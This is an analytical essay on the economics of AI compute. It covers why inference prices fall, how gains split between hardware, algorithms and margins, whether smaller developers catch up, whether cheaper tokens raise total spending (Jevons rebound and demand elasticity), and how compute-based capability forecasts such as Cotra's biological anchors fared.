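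Prices can also fall without costs falling. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that part of the fall may be a subsidy to users, because investors have allowed AI companies to make large losses. However, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 exceeded the reported cost of running its models, including for free users, so it doesn't seem to have sold inference below its running cost overall, though it may have done so for particular models. A subsidy would make prices fall faster than costs only if it grew, because a constant subsidy would lower every year's price by the same proportion.

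### How much each cause contributes

If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, hardware accounts for about 25% of a fivefold annual fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5), and everything else must cut the price 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). For a thirteenfold annual fall, hardware accounts for about 16% (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 13), and everything else must cut the price 8.7-fold a year (13 ÷ 1.49).

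Hardware's share of the fall in price would be larger if hardware has improved by more than 49% a year for serving models, as the growth in capacity for agents indicates. A twofold gain each year would account for 43% of a fivefold annual fall in price and 27% of a thirteenfold one. Even the 49% gain would account for almost four fifths of the slower fall in Zhu's index.

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Its price should then fall mainly because of better technology. Dividing the open-weight trend by the hardware trend leaves the part due to better algorithms. If prices fall faster once proprietary models are included, the difference may come from thinner margins. Their published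 rates imply the following split, with shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Yearly factor (share of the fall) | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43 (21%) | 1.43 (15%) |
| Algorithms | 3.2 (70%) | 3.3 (48%) |
| Margins | 1.15 (9%) | 2.5 (37%) |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware factor seems to contain a small error. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of computation falls 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI estimate they cite gives 30% as the yearly gain in performance per dollar. That would make the factor 1.30 instead of 1.43, although 1.43 is closer to the recent gain for chips that companies bought.

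The margin estimates are much less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for open-weight models is 2.2 to 9.6, nearly the same as the interval for all models, so the margin effect could easily be zero. On AIME, proprietary developers may simply have made faster technical progress in mathematics. Cutting margins also can't keep lowering prices for long because, as with chips, each cut lowers the price only once. Cutting a gross margin from 80% to 40% reduces the price to a third. A seller that reduced its price to a third every year for three years this way, and ended with a 40% margin, would have had to start with a margin of about 98%.

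"Algorithms" in this split covers every technical improvement other than better chips. It includes better training data, mixture of experts and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Those outputs can include worked answers, which are often easier to learn from than ordinary text. Companies rarely publish enough detail to estimate how much of the price fall comes from distillation.

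New small models account for much of the fall in price, regardless of how developers train them. Zhu attributes 43% of the September 2025 drop to GPT-5 nano and 21% to GPT-5 mini, both small versions of OpenAI's flagship. Two small versions of GPT-4.1 account for nearly all of the drop in May.

### How researchers measure better training methods

The compute-equivalent gain measures algorithmic efficiency in training. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with 1/f of the compute, the gain is f. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000, or 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, taken from a 2024 study.

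In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and changed one feature at a time. Most features improved efficiency less than twofold. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language model. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains are multiplied. Even with rough estimates for untested improvements, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

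Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of 2017's models about 77 times. This happens when the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one. The gain is then

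f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows 63% a year if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. That is about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

Extrapolating to a typical large run of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of that gain. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the algorithmic gain over the decade may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware under Moore's law. A developer with little compute may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

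The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts shows efficiency growing 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but only a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend may be counting gains from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers made years ago.

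These results rely on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 run was about a million times larger than the smallest runs used to fit the trend. The study also leaves out experiments on training data and stops before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. It's good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but weak evidence about how fast methods are improving now.

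Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a language model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the method. The slope k comes from Meta's Llama models, which used the same recipe at different sizes. If b rises by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. For frontier models alone, the central estimate is ninefold.

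The uncertainty is very large because k is in the exponent. If k were half as large, the sixfold fall would become 34-fold. The estimate ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which Llama family sets the slope. At the high end, a developer could repeat a leading run a year later with a fiftieth of the compute.

Followers can catch up quickly even if progress at the frontier is slower, because they can distil a model that already exists, while the leader has to find out how to build a better one. The rate at which old results get cheaper may therefore overstate how much new methods help the developer of the largest model.

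Gains in training efficiency can also make inference cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule that the compute per token served rises roughly with the square root of training compute, because developers enlarge the model and its training text together. A threefold gain in training efficiency would then cut the cost of producing each token by a factor of only about 1.7 (√3). If answers stay the same length, training efficiency would have to improve ninefold a year to produce the threefold yearly saving that they attribute to algorithms. That is possible on the newer estimates. But a developer can also reach the threefold saving with slower progress in training efficiency, by training a smaller model for longer, distilling a larger one or improving the serving software.

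### Why the bill for the best model rises

A reasoning model often gives better answers when it spends more computation on them. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes a tension in which the best results cost more to produce while older results quickly get cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best-performing model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks. Suppose a given capability gets ten times cheaper in a year while the cost of running the best model triples. A task that cost $1 with last year's best model now costs 10 cents at the same quality, or $3 with the new best model. A customer who uses the new model therefore pays 30 times as much as one who is satisfied with last year's quality.

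The high-effort setting of o3 was an early extreme, at about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. More recent models also differ widely in running cost. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, reports Li's estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent on the Anthropic model therefore uses roughly 30 to 60 times as much chip capacity as one on the DeepSeek model.

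Part of the progress on benchmarks comes from this extra spending. Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 at constant cost. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Extra spending explains less of the progress in software and mathematics, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making every answer more expensive.

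These frontier results rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Among the seven on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference to the rate of progress. The 3- to 18-fold range therefore roughly describes 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models were new, and that pace may not continue.

### Do smaller developers catch up?

Pilz and colleagues use two functions to describe how a developer's budget determines the performance of its model:

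performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how much performance those operations produce. When either improves, a given performance takes less money (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone with $1,000 in 2021 could keep the savings or, unless accuracy was already close to its limit, train a more accurate classifier.

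If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a developer with 1/m of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after

ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years

Better chips contribute a factor of 1.49 and better algorithms a factor of 3, so g is about 4.5. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about a year and a half behind, and stays that far behind if both budgets grow at the same rate. If the leader's spending triples every year and the follower's stays constant, the delay grows by about nine months a year.

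Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that such a leader will eventually have little advantage in capability, because the returns to extra compute diminish. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the gap in prediction error as

gap = A(C₀g^t)^(−α) − A(C₀(gs)^t)^(−α)

where t is time in years, C₀ is the compute both developers start with, s is the yearly growth in the leader's spending, and A and α are constants. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. The table shows what happens if α is 0.15, close to a standard estimate, g is 4.5 and s is 3. Both developers start with an error of 1, not counting the error that no amount of training can remove.

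| Years | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap | Follower's delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 7.3 |

The gap grows for a little over three years and then starts to close. After ten years it's small, but the follower is more than seven years behind and has five times the leader's error. The example exaggerates how long a leader can keep extending its lead, since tripling a budget every year for ten years makes it 59,000 times as large.

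Whether the gap between the two developers closes therefore depends on what users value. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The size of an improvement in reliability also depends on the measure. Going from 99% to 99.9% correct adds less than one percentage point but cuts errors tenfold. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours may soon see little difference between two good models, while one who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible could keep benefiting from the better one.

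This largely reconciles the MIT argument with Pilz and colleagues, who also say that a performance ceiling lets smaller developers catch up. The disagreement is about how common such ceilings are. Many routine tasks probably have one, because an answer only has to be good enough. Research, software development and competition between companies are less likely to have one soon.

The formula also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. The MIT group's experiments suggest instead that developers with the most compute benefit most from them. In the extreme case where the follower gains only from better chips, its error after ten years would be 0.55 instead of 0.10. The gap would be 0.53, more than six times as large as in the table. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders may also keep new methods secret.

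Distillation and open-weight releases help followers catch up without repeating the leader's training run. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that open-weight models often match expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost on GPQA Diamond, while proprietary models mostly had the highest scores. That pattern fits both the access effect and a lasting lead at the top. It isn't a direct test of the convergence argument, because open-weight developers have also increased their spending.

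A small gap in performance can still matter a lot where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading. For misuse, absolute performance matters more. A model that can help someone attack computer networks can still do so after better models appear, and the access effect makes that ability available to more people each year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the companies that spend the most on compute, which gives those companies and governments some time to prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

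## Whether cheaper AI leads to more computing in total

As AI gets cheaper, the world buys more of it and spends more on it, which looks like what Jevons described with coal, but most of the growth seems to come from better models and new kinds of use. When economists try to isolate the response to price, they mostly find that a 1% price cut raises use by about 1% or less, which is too little to raise spending. Growth could therefore slow down even if prices keep falling.

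### Jevons's coal and the rebound formula

Jevons feared in 1865 that Britain would exhaust its cheap coal, and that more efficient engines would speed this up. An engine that burns less coal costs less to run, so more mills and mines can afford one. He cited Scottish ironmakers, who cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while their total coal consumption rose tenfold.

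Economists call the part of an expected saving that disappears in this way the rebound. If a company expects to save $100 but spends $40 of it on extra requests, the rebound is 40%. A rebound above 100%, called backfire, means that the efficiency gain raises total consumption. Jevons claimed that this happened with coal.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, cutting the price by a factor g has two effects:

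use is multiplied by g^e

spending is multiplied by g^(e − 1)

The rebound is then (g^e − 1) ÷ (g − 1). For a tenfold price cut, the formulas give these results:

| Elasticity | Use multiplied by | Spending multiplied by | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 | 2.0 | 211% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, spending falls by two thirds although use triples. At 1.3, spending doubles.

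The formulas apply differently to chips and software. Better chips lower the price of an operation, so "use" counts operations. Total computing then rises at any elasticity above zero, and only the effect on spending is uncertain. Better software, the case that resembles Jevons's coal, lowers the number of operations per answer, so "use" counts answers and total computing follows the second formula. If a new method needs half the operations for the same answer, total computing falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one.

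### Growth that price doesn't explain

Use also depends on how good the models are, how many people know about them and how many products contain them. If A stands for everything except price, then

growth of use = growth of A × g^e

Token counts show only the left side, so rising use at falling prices is no proof of elastic demand.

Token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that handles about 2% of the world's tokens, has grown far more than lower prices can plausibly explain. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 11.4 billion tokens in January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, nearly 1,400-fold. The price customers paid per token fell by about half. If the lower price had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be above 10 (ln 1,400 ÷ ln 2), which is implausible. Even with an elasticity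 of 2, halving the price would only quadruple use, and other causes would have to account for the remaining 340-fold rise.

The result also depends on how the fall in prices is measured. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that OpenRouter prices fell 71% a year after adjusting for capability, speed and other features. At that rate, prices fell about 17-fold between January 2024 and April 2026, and the same growth in tokens would imply an elasticity of 2.6. That figure is still far too high, because growth from customers who joined for other reasons is counted as a response to lower prices.

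Chip sales raise the same difficulty. If price were the only cause of their growth, the elasticity would be about 1.8 for 2024 to 2025 and more than 6 for the year before. Spending tripled in that earlier year, although performance per dollar hardly improved. Buyers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, and the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release probably had little to do with price. With an elasticity of 1.3, a 49% gain in performance per dollar would raise yearly spending by only 13%.

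Electricity is the closest counterpart to Jevons's coal. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power rose 4.25-fold in 2025 and the power capacity of its data centres about 3.2-fold. Computing per watt therefore rose by about a third, which offset only a small part of the growth in computing. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) describes a similar case at Google, which warned that AI's energy demand could make emissions harder to cut despite large efficiency gains. Neither case shows that efficiency caused the growth. AI can also save energy elsewhere. According to *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026), a fractional saving of η per unit of use disappears once use rises by η ÷ (1 − η). A 40% saving, the top of the paper's range for AI that manages buildings, would disappear only if use rose by 67%.

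### Elasticity estimates from market data

The cleanest test compares companies that sell the same open-weight model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 32,539 daily observations from public OpenRouter data. It estimates how the logarithm of daily tokens varies with the logarithm of price, after accounting for each provider's speed, delay and maximum text length.

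Comparing all open-weight models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Controlling for each model's lasting quality raised the estimate to 1.08. The strictest version, which also controlled for lasting differences between providers and daily swings in each model's popularity, gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

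An elasticity of 1.11 for one provider doesn't imply backfire for the whole market, because a provider that cuts its price takes customers from others selling the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also picks the provider for many requests, partly by price, so some of the response to a price cut comes from the software rather than from customers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against Jevons's paradox in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run because firms need time to decide how much to use AI.

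Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with OpenRouter's own records and got similar results for the first two versions, 0.45 and 1.17. In the strictest version, higher prices went with slightly more use, but the result was not statistically different from zero. The 95% interval implied by their figures excludes any elasticity above about 0.4. This is a serious problem for the estimate of 1.11, although the strictest version relies on small price changes that many customers may never notice.

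Zhang and colleagues instead compared 261 versions of open and proprietary models from February 2024 to May 2026. After accounting for capability, speed and other features, they found a price elasticity of about 0.7 for the median version. They could not find price changes unrelated to demand, so they don't present this as a causal effect. If expensive versions have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true response to price is stronger. An elasticity below one is also hard to reconcile with profit-maximising sellers, who could earn more by raising the price and serving fewer tokens.

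In the same data, capability has a much larger effect than price. Halving a version's price is associated with a market share about 1.6 times as large, while improving capability by one standard deviation across all priced models is associated with a share about 15 times as large. A seller with a weaker model would therefore have to charge far less to make up for it.

Another study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), covers 100 trillion tokens and also finds that demand is inelastic overall. It reports "some evidence of Jevons Paradox" for cheap, fast models, because customers used them for many more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. But higher token use at a lower price shows only that the elasticity is above zero. Backfire would also require the lower price to increase either spending on these models or the computing behind them.

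The record for cloud computing is longer. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a demand elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. It also cites more recent studies that found elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between guaranteed and interruptible machines. The lower recent figures could mean that demand became less elastic as the market matured, but the studies' methods differ too much to establish this.

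Over weeks or months, an elasticity between 0.5 and 1 fits most of the evidence. The long-run elasticity is probably higher. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that demand for inference will be elastic because lower prices make new applications worthwhile, and companies need time to build them. Demirer and colleagues also found that two popular models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, gained users without immediately drawing them away from other models. New releases can therefore enlarge the market, but this finding doesn't show how much of the growth was due to price.

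### Token demand against serving capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared growth in token use with growth in AI chips' capacity to serve it. Google's token volume had grown about tenfold in a year, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated similar growth across all providers. Capacity was growing only 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model size and request length. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year.

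However, there was still plenty of capacity for short requests. Exponential View estimated that the world used 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including input. With eight input tokens for every output token, that is about 560 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion a second, about 36 times as many. At the growth rates above, demand would take a little over three years to catch up.

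Epoch AI based its warning of a shortage mainly on agents. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the Blackwell chips could produce only 500 million a second. The shortage could therefore have been close or years away, depending on how long requests get and how widely heavy use spreads.

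Epoch AI calls its demand figures imperfect because no one outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. If small models account for most of the growth, the number of tokens can grow much faster than the computing used to produce them. The totals are also uncertain, with Borri and colleagues estimating world use at 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month, about half of Exponential View's figure. The comparison also counts chips as if they served customers full time, although developers use many of them for research.

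Token counts also include the cached text that agents re-read. On OpenRouter, cached tokens grew to 40–50% of all tokens by April 2026. If their share rises from zero to half while total tokens grow tenfold, the number processed from scratch grows only fivefold. Part of the gap between tenfold demand and 3.4-fold capacity may therefore come from counting cached tokens the same as those processed from scratch.

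Later figures show both usage and capacity growing faster. Zhang and colleagues put OpenRouter's volume at 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026, about ten times Borri and colleagues' figure for April, though some of that growth probably came from customers moving to the platform. Epoch AI's later index shows capacity for agent work rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a chip overview described as explaining "why demand continues to outstrip supply".

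### Who gains when capacity is short

If demand at current prices grows by a factor d and capacity by a smaller factor k, sellers can balance the two by multiplying the price by

(d ÷ k)^(1/e)

If demand grew tenfold and capacity 3.4-fold, the price would rise 2.9-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 4.7-fold at 0.7. Low elasticity makes backfire less likely, but it also means the price must rise more in a shortage to bring use down to what the chips can serve.

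When prices rise this way, chip owners keep much of the gain from better hardware, and tokens go to the customers who can pay most. Epoch AI expected companies to reserve the largest models for valuable work such as coding, and everyday users to move to smaller models that would soon match the previous year's best.

Sellers can also ration access without changing the price. Anthropic lowered its usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Customers who get access still pay the low price, while others wait or go to a competitor. Sellers seem to prefer such methods to changing list prices. Zhang and colleagues find that the list price of a paid model version changed in only 3.5% of weeks.

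Such a shortage would raise token prices generally, but no general rise had appeared on OpenRouter by October 2026. Adjusted for capability, prices there had fallen by an average of about 70% a year since early 2024, because new versions offered more for the same money. Weighted by use, the prices of versions already on sale rose by about 11% a year, mainly because the low launch prices of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had ended.

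The shortage was clearer in the chip market, where rents rose early in the year and Anthropic paid extra for computing at short notice in the third quarter. Customers who could switch to new, efficient models therefore still got much of the gain, while chip owners took more of it from developers that needed capacity immediately.

### Why cheaper AI could raise spending

The best argument for backfire is that AI might replace other things companies pay for, especially human labour. Epoch AI made this argument in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model with unusually little computing. Some commentators expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, cited Jevons and predicted they would need more.

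Epoch AI considers the comparison with energy misleading. Most studies of modern energy markets find a rebound below 100%, so efficiency still saves energy. Whether efficiency raises consumption depends on the market. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, whereas better fuel economy in cars has mostly just lowered costs.

What matters more, in Epoch AI's view, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. In the standard economic model with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, making AI cheaper by a factor g multiplies the ratio of AI spending to spending on everything else by

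g^(σ − 1)

Suppose a company spends 1% of its budget on AI and the price falls tenfold. If σ is 2, AI's share rises to about 9%, because the company replaces much of its other spending with AI. If σ is 0.5, the share falls to about 0.3%, because the company needs only a little more AI alongside its staff and equipment. When AI's share of the budget is small, σ is close to the price elasticity of demand for AI.

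If AI could replace workers in every task, the increase in computing could be very large. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, while spending on computing hardware is about 0.6%. Epoch AI argues that such AI would give businesses reason to spend as much on computing as they now spend on wages, which would raise computing's share of output a hundredfold. This argument assumes AI that can do all human work, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a price cut on today's models.

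Better algorithms can also raise spending on training, because the performance effect makes larger runs more worthwhile. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations to do this, since they should improve results even at the largest scale. It notes that compute spending has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, though spending might have grown even faster without them. As with token counts, the increase may also have another cause, because investors' hopes for AI rose over the same years.

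### The case for saturation

The history of ordinary computers shows that high elasticity need not last. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold after inflation. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing to about 1% of US output by 2000, but that share then fell even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, as with mobile phones, since most people gain little from a second one. AI could follow the same path if it stays roughly as capable as today's chatbots and nearly everyone already has a good one.

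The fibre-optic boom shows the risk of building capacity for expected growth. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. It had briefly grown that fast in the mid-1990s, but was soon only about doubling each year. Engineers had also learned to send many signals through one fibre at once, so each cable could carry far more. Much of the fibre lay unused for years, prices collapsed, and the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Traffic kept growing rapidly throughout, but that did not protect spending on new capacity. AI chips were still scarce in late 2026, unlike fibre in 2001, but relying on forecasts of tenfold yearly growth in tokens carries a similar risk.

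Company budgets could also limit spending. An engineer with a fixed limit of $300 a day can use twice as many tokens when the price halves, but the bill stays at $300. A binding budget therefore makes the elasticity exactly one, and spending rises only when managers raise the limit. An engineer who used the full $300 every working day would spend about $70,000 a year. Most companies spend far less per employee. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Spending could grow a great deal if more employees used AI as heavily as that engineer, but only if their employers found the work worth the money.

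Tokens are often a small part of what a task costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that making AI evaluations of work cheaper may not lead to many more of them if companies still have to pay for integration and human review. If a task takes $1 of tokens and $9 of an employee's time to check the result, a tenfold cut in token prices lowers the total from $10 to $9.10. Even if demand for the whole task has an elasticity of 1.3, the company orders only 13% more of it, and its spending on tokens falls by almost 90%. Cheaper tokens would have a much larger effect if AI could also do the checking.

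Against this, *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because they can always turn more computation into longer reasoning or a wider search. This is true only as long as the extra computation improves the answer enough to justify its cost, and for many tasks it soon stops doing so.

OpenRouter's customers already choose very different models for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, customers who used models for translation paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens and chose models well below the frontier, while programmers chose the most capable models of any group. Zhang and colleagues show that programmers also switch models quickly. A leading model loses half of its share of programming tokens in nine weeks, but its share of translation tokens doesn't shrink in the first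 year.

Demand for better translation may therefore be close to saturation, but translation accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use. Programming accounts for half. Agents that call outside tools, many of them for coding, grew from almost none of OpenRouter's total tokens in early 2024 to about half in April 2026. Total demand can keep growing as long as new uses of this size appear faster than demand for existing uses levels off.

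## What the split means for forecasts of AI capability

Predicting AI capability from chip prices requires assuming what share of computation goes to the training runs that produce new models. That share has changed a lot within a few years, and it can rise only so far. The best-known forecast of this kind got hardware prices roughly right but now looks about twenty years too slow, mainly because it underestimated the effect of better methods. Forecast dates now depend most on whether one assumes that methods would keep improving at the same pace if compute grew more slowly.

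### From chip prices to capability

Compute-based forecasts mostly follow one chain. They take the useful compute in a model's final training run, multiply it by algorithmic efficiency, and estimate what the resulting model can do:

effective compute of a model = spending × operations per dollar × utilisation × share for the final run × algorithmic efficiency

capability = F(effective compute)

F is the forecaster's guess about how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces. It can be a threshold of effective compute above which AI can do a certain job, or a curve fitted to test results.

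Spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency can all grow for many years. Utilisation and the share of compute used for final training runs can't exceed 100%, so raising either speeds up growth only temporarily. OpenAI put about a tenth of its research compute into final training runs in 2024. Using all of it for them would make the runs ten times as large, equivalent to 20 months of growth at fourfold a year.

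### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this chain in a July 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain and all the computation that evolution performed. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much compute, and her median date was 2050.

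Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) who took part in a 2022 tournament. The table converts their halving and doubling times into yearly growth and adds later estimates.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in operations per dollar | 32% a year | 18% a year | 49% a year (2023 to 2025) |
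| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $390 million (GPT-4.5), $500 million (Grok 4) |
| Later growth in that cost | 41% a year, then slower | 9% a year | – |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 22% to 41% a year | 54% a year | about 200% a year |

Cotra considered her hardware forecast the one most likely to be "knowably mistaken", yet its growth rate has held up fairly well. At 32% a year, a dollar buys four times as much computation after five years, and at 49% it buys seven times as much. The starting level was a bigger problem. In 2022 Cotra noted that a newer chip did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used, that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and that utilisation seemed to have risen from a third to about half. Together these corrections raise the operations per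 dollar 6- to 13-fold, equivalent to six to nine years of progress at her growth rate. The utilisation correction now looks mistaken, since Nvidia's training jobs averaged 25% in 2025.

Cotra's spending forecast was too high for a single training run by a factor of about two, and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of more than ten. But OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, well above Cotra's $1 billion. She had based her long-run spending trend on what companies would pay for a whole project and the ratio of that amount to spending on the final run. OpenAI's ratio turned out to be about ten to one. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the industry's willingness to pay and still have overestimated spending on individual training runs.

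Cotra's assumption about algorithms caused the largest error in her forecast. She said she had spent the least time on it. She started from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for a task as broad as transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts actual growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold gains from algorithms. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year.

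According to the retrospective, the AI of 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude short of the goal. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would cover that distance in 31 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in less than 12. The resulting dates are 2051, which is close to Cotra's median, and 2032, which is close to current expectations. The calculation is crude because it assumes constant growth, while Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025 and more slowly after 2040. A later model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's, gave a median of 2043. With updated inputs it gives 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

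Spending matters almost as much. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the model's median forecast moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly.

### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. It probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further on tasks.

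Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for the first phase, pre-training, as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would give the same performance, so the final run would cost about a ninth as much.

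OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have taken more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and more high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI chose the smaller model, and its spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

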